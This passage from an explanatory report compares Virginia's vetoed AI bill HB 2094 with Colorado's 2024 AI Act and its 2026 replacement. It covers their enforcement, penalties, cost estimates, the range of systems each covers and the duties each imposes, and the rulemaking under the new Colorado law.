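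HB 2094 "empowered" Virginia's attorney general to issue a civil investigative demand, a formal order to hand over information before any lawsuit, but did not require one. The Transparency Coalition and Greenberg Traurig both wrote, incorrectly, that the attorney general had to issue one before taking enforcement action. Before suing, the attorney general did have to consult the company about whether it could fix the violation. The attorney general could then allow 45 days for a fix, after considering factors such as the number of violations, the company's size, and the likelihood of injury to the public.

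The rules on documents were a more important difference. Colorado's attorney general could ask any deployer for its impact assessments without suspecting it of anything. Shook, Hardy & Bacon welcomed Virginia's limits on such requests as an end to "fishing expeditions". Virginia also let companies withhold trade secrets from the attorney general if they said they were doing so. Colorado let companies label material as secret but gave them no express right to withhold it. Together with the lack of a duty to report discrimination, these limits would have left Virginia's attorney general heavily dependent on complaints. Yet the bill would have given people in Anna's position no right to the explanation that might have prompted them to complain.

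Private lawsuits might have filled part of the gap. Neither measure let consumers sue under it, but Alston & Bird warned that plaintiffs often use such laws to support negligence claims, particularly when those claims depend on what was reasonable.

Colorado's Act left penalties to the state's consumer protection law by making each violation an unfair trade practice. FindLaw's copy of that law shows a maximum of $20,000 per violation, with a separate violation counted for each consumer or transaction. A legislative summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protection Act*, confirms that figure and the $50,000 maximum for violations against elderly people. For Virginia, Andrews reported a range of $1,000 to $10,000, but that range applied only to wilful violations, and the maximum for others was $1,000.

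Virginia's bill also didn't explain how to count violations, providing only that "each violation" was separate. If a lender failed to give 500 applicants the required notice, the maximum penalty in Colorado would have been $10 million. In Virginia, if the court counted each applicant separately, the maximum would have been $500,000, or $5 million if the failure was wilful. If the court counted only one violation, the lender would have owed at most $1,000, or $10,000 if wilful, plus the state's legal costs.

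## Why did the narrower bill fail, and what became of Colorado's law?

Virginia's governor, the Republican Glenn Youngkin, vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025, the last day he could act on it. In a one-page message, *Governor's Veto* (2025), he called the bill a "burdensome artificial intelligence regulatory framework" that would hold back the state's economy just as its AI industry was taking off. He thought its rules were too rigid for a fast-moving technology and especially hard on "smaller firms and startups that lack large legal compliance departments". He added that existing laws on discrimination, privacy, data use and libel already protected consumers.

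Youngkin did not name any provision he wanted changed. Andrews (2025) pointed out in *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill* that he could have returned the bill with amendments, and Maldonado had told colleagues she was open to more changes. That he vetoed it instead suggests he objected to the whole approach. The veto was also final in practice, because an override needed two-thirds of both chambers and the bill had only narrowly passed each.

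His point about small firms was the strongest, since the bill lacked Colorado's partial exemption for businesses with fewer than fifty employees. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) had made the same complaint in a February letter urging a veto, noting that Virginia's privacy law gave small businesses relief. But an amendment could have fixed this omission. The "principal basis" test would also have kept many small firms outside the bill, because it excluded most systems whose output a person properly considered.

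Youngkin's appeal to existing law is harder to judge. HB 2094 would have left older discrimination claims intact and added information that might help people bring them. An applicant can sue over a discriminatory rejection without any AI law, but may never learn that software was involved. Youngkin's other decisions were at least consistent with his argument. The Transparency Coalition's *Virginia Gov. Youngkin signs one AI bill, vetoes another* (2025) reported that on the day he vetoed HB 2094, he signed another of Maldonado's bills, HB 2124, which was meant to extend defamation law to AI-generated content. He had also set standards for the state government's use of AI by executive order in 2024.

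### The cost estimates

Youngkin gave no figure for the cost of compliance. The largest of several estimates in circulation came from the Chamber of Progress, whose chief executive, Adam Kovacevich, wrote in Cardinal News' *Virginia leads the country in tech talent* (2025) that the bill could cost the state's "AI stakeholders" $290 million, with further costs at each model update. CIO Dive dated the group's analysis to February. Neither article explained the method, who counted as a stakeholder, or how many years the figure covered.

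In the same op-ed, Kovacevich valued Virginia's AI sector at $1.71 billion. A bill with such a narrow trigger is unlikely to have cost the sector 17% of its value. The estimate is more plausible if "stakeholders" included the banks, landlords and employers that merely use AI, but Kovacevich did not say whether it did.

After the veto, Workplace Privacy Report's *Virginia's Governor Vetos AI Bill* (2025) gave a much lower figure, nearly $30 million in costs to AI developers. The figure directly followed a sentence about the governor's message, so readers could easily have taken it for his. National Law Review's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Artificial Intelligence Bill HB 2094* (2025) attributed it to unnamed "industry analysts". The tenfold gap between the estimates remains unexplained. The lower one may cover only developers and the higher one everyone with duties under the bill. Someone may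 also have misplaced a decimal point, turning $290 million into $29 million, or "nearly $30 million".

In January, before House and Senate committees rewrote the bill, the Virginia Institute for Public Policy (2025), another opponent, had warned that small businesses could pay between $10,000 and $500,000 a year and large corporations more than $10 million. These estimates show how opponents made their case, but they are poor evidence of what compliance would have cost.

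### Whom the narrowing won over

Some consumer advocates were glad the bill failed. EPIC's *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) called it "almost meaningless in practice" because of its loopholes, and quoted EPIC law fellow Kara Williams, who was "pleased to see it vetoed". Grace Gedye of Consumer Reports appreciated the bill's intent but told Pluribus News' *Youngkin AI veto signals growing anti-regulation push* (2025) that legislators "should be setting their sights higher".

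Maldonado was disappointed. She had described the bill as a balancing act between "competing perspectives that are often diametrically opposed", and had told a radio programme shortly before the veto that she was prepared to reintroduce it in 2026. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition hoped legislators would return to the issue "with renewed energy".

The narrowing seems to have won little support. Verizon and the state's broadband association came to support the amended bill, but the Chamber of Progress and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce did not. Pluribus News reported that the bill passed along party lines, whereas the Transparency Coalition claimed bipartisan support. Democrats held 51 seats in the House and the final bill received 52 votes, so at least one Republican must have voted for it, which is bipartisan support only in a minimal sense. A stronger bill might have failed in the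 Senate, where a single Democratic defection would have produced a tie. But the most important limits were in the bill from the start, so the votes don't show how much support those limits gained.

Rice's finding that the bill was narrower than Colorado's Act but still resembled it helps explain why it displeased both consumer groups, which disliked how narrow it was, and industry groups, which disliked the resemblance. Kovacevich told Youngkin to learn from Colorado, where legislators were already considering changes. According to Davis Polk's *Virginia governor vetoes AI bill targeting algorithmic discrimination* (2025), Youngkin vetoed the bill even though observers considered it friendlier to business than Colorado's.

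National politics had also changed since Colorado acted. The Trump administration was warning against "excessive regulation" of AI. In March 2025, Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican legislator in Texas, replaced his own Colorado-style bill with one mainly about the state government's use of AI. Matthew Scherer of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, did not think support for regulation was declining. He told Pluribus News that short legislative sessions and budget crises had held back bills, and that nobody had expected strong laws from Republican states that year.

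In their October 2025 review of the year for FPF, Gluck, Do and Rice found that no state had enacted a new standalone law on high-risk AI in 2025. Legislators had turned to disclosure rules instead, although Colorado's definitions remained influential. Seven months later, Colorado made a similar shift toward disclosure rules.

### How Colorado's Act ended

Colorado's Act was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to 30 June, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that singled out the Act as "excessive State regulation" and directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued in federal court to overturn the Act as unconstitutional. The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, according to Holland & Knight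 (2026). Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce the Act that summer.

Polis signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. Federal pressure probably sped up the replacement but was not its only cause. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* traced the new law to several years of negotiations between people who wanted more regulation and people who feared that the original Act would drive technology companies away. Senator Rodriguez, who had sponsored the 2024 Act, also sponsored its replacement.

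The lawsuit left some doubt about the start date. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, expected the new law to take effect on 1 January 2027 unless the suit delayed it. In early October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the litigation was continuing and enforcement was suspended, though xAI's suit had challenged the old Act. On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave 1 January as the start date.

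### Which systems the new law covers

Colorado's 2026 law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, replaced "high-risk AI systems" with "automated decision-making technology". It defines this as technology that processes personal data and uses computation to produce output for making, guiding or assisting a decision about someone. Because the definition does not mention machine learning or inference, it covers programs that score applicants by hand-written rules. Virginia's bill excluded such programs, and Colorado's old Act might not have covered them.

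The technology must also "materially influence" a consequential decision. Its output must be a "non-de minimis" (more than trivial) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. This test is somewhat stricter than the old Act's, because it may exclude a score that could have changed the result but did not.

It is still much broader than Virginia's "principal basis" test. In the earlier example, Virginia's bill would probably not have covered the scoring tool, because the recruiter also used their own judgement. The 2026 law covers the tool if the score carries more than trivial weight and affects who gets an interview, no matter how carefully the recruiter reads the applications.

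The new law also excludes the use of a system to summarise or organise information for human review, provided that the system does not produce a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the result. This exclusion is narrower than Virginia's exemption for any "preparatory task". But a summary can still influence a recruiter by what it omits, and an employer could argue that such a summary contains no inference.

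Colorado moved towards Virginia in its treatment of developers. They have duties only if they intended, marketed or contracted for their product to be used in consequential decisions, or if they learn that customers are using it that way in line with its intended uses. An employer's duties depend on how it uses the product. If an employer configured a general text-analysis tool to reject applicants, the employer would be covered even if the developer was not. Virginia's "specifically intended" test might have excluded both.

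The range of people and decisions changed less evenly:

- The new law expressly protects employees as well as job applicants, while Virginia's bill excluded people acting in an employment context.
- It covers a higher interest rate or insurance premium only if the difference is reasonably likely to limit or fundamentally alter someone's access. The old Act covered cost and terms generally, and Virginia's bill covered neither.
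- It drops legal services, which both earlier measures included.
- It exempts most organizations covered by HIPAA, except in employment decisions. The hospital that recommended less care for black patients would owe them only a general notice that it used advanced technologies, although state discrimination law would still apply.

### What companies must do

Colorado cut the law's duties far more than its coverage. The 2026 law does not require reasonable care, a risk management programme or impact assessments, so it has no rebuttable presumption for companies that comply. Virginia's bill had kept all of these provisions, which accounted for most of its structural similarity to Colorado's original act. Colorado also dropped the duty to report discrimination to the attorney general, which Virginia's bill had also left out.

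| | Colorado Act (2024) | Virginia bill | Colorado law (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence required | Assists a decision and could alter it | Principal basis for the decision | More than trivial factor that affects the outcome |
| Reasonable care | Yes | Yes | No |
| Risk programme and impact assessment | Yes | Yes | No |
| Notice of AI use | Before the decision | By the time the system interacts with the consumer | Before use; a prominent public notice is enough |
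| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Only if the company used data from other sources | Within 30 days |
| Human review | On appeal, where technically feasible | On appeal, with the same limit on data sources | Where commercially reasonable |
| Right to cure | None | 45 days, if the attorney general allows it | 60 days until 2030, if the attorney general thinks a cure possible |

Colorado narrowed its law mostly by cutting the duties it imposes, and the new law covers many systems. Virginia's bill would have covered few systems but imposed more duties on them.

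The remaining duties are mainly about information. Developers must tell deployers the product's purpose, how it should not be used, its known limitations, and the categories of data used to train it. Virginia's bill had dropped the training data requirement. Developers must also tell deployers when a product's limitations change. If a developer discovered that its hiring tool marked down older applicants, it would probably have to warn the employers already using it, which Virginia's bill did not expressly require.

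After an unfavourable decision, the deployer must describe the decision and the system's role in plain language, and explain how to ask for details such as the system's name and the sources of the personal data. The old Act required more, because the deployer had to give the "principal reasons" for the decision. Under the new law, a lender could describe the part its software played without explaining why the applicant scored badly, though the attorney general's rules may require more. The right to an explanation applies wherever the data came from. Anna, whose online lender judged her only on her own application form, would have this right under Colorado's new law but would not have had it under Virginia's bill.

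Human review also has a different purpose in the new law. In Virginia, a person's involvement could take a system outside the bill, and the text didn't specify how thorough that person had to be. Colorado instead offers human review to people who have received an unfavourable decision. The reviewer must have training and the authority to overturn the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not "default to the system output". A recruiter who approved every ranking without reading the applications would not meet this standard. The phrase "to the extent commercially reasonable" weakens the requirement because it gives companies with thousands of rejected applicants an argument for refusing review.

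The new law relies on existing statutes to address discrimination, much as Youngkin and Kovacevich had recommended for Virginia. But it also specifies that using an automated system is no defence under those statutes. Courts must divide fault between the developer and the deployer in proportion to each one's responsibility, and a contract generally cannot shift the cost of a company's own discrimination to the other party.

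Only the attorney general can enforce the new disclosure rules, and he or she does not have to give companies time to correct knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave the attorney general's department $46,190 for the 2026–27 budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post, so enforcement will probably depend heavily on complaints at first.

### The argument over the rules

The statute requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations and human review by 1 January 2027, and allows rules on the meaning of "materially influence". Weiser's office published a first draft on 11 August 2026. The draft offered a lower and a higher threshold for a "non-de minimis" factor, according to the Taiwanese news report *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026). A revised draft followed on 6 October and a public hearing on 26 October.

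The revised draft included a presumption about when a system materially influences a decision. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that the presumption went further than the statute. The Chamber also wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. Weiser's office had offered only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw replied that such a statement would not bind the office later. Technology and banking groups also complained about timing at the hearing, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls for Longer Compliance Window*.

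FPF also filed comments on the draft. EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay asked for stronger rules. Kara Williams, who had welcomed Virginia's veto, testified for EPIC. The choice of threshold will determine how many tools that only advise a human are covered by the law. That choice could hardly restore Virginia's test, though, because the statute itself lists scoring and recommending among the ways a system can affect a decision.
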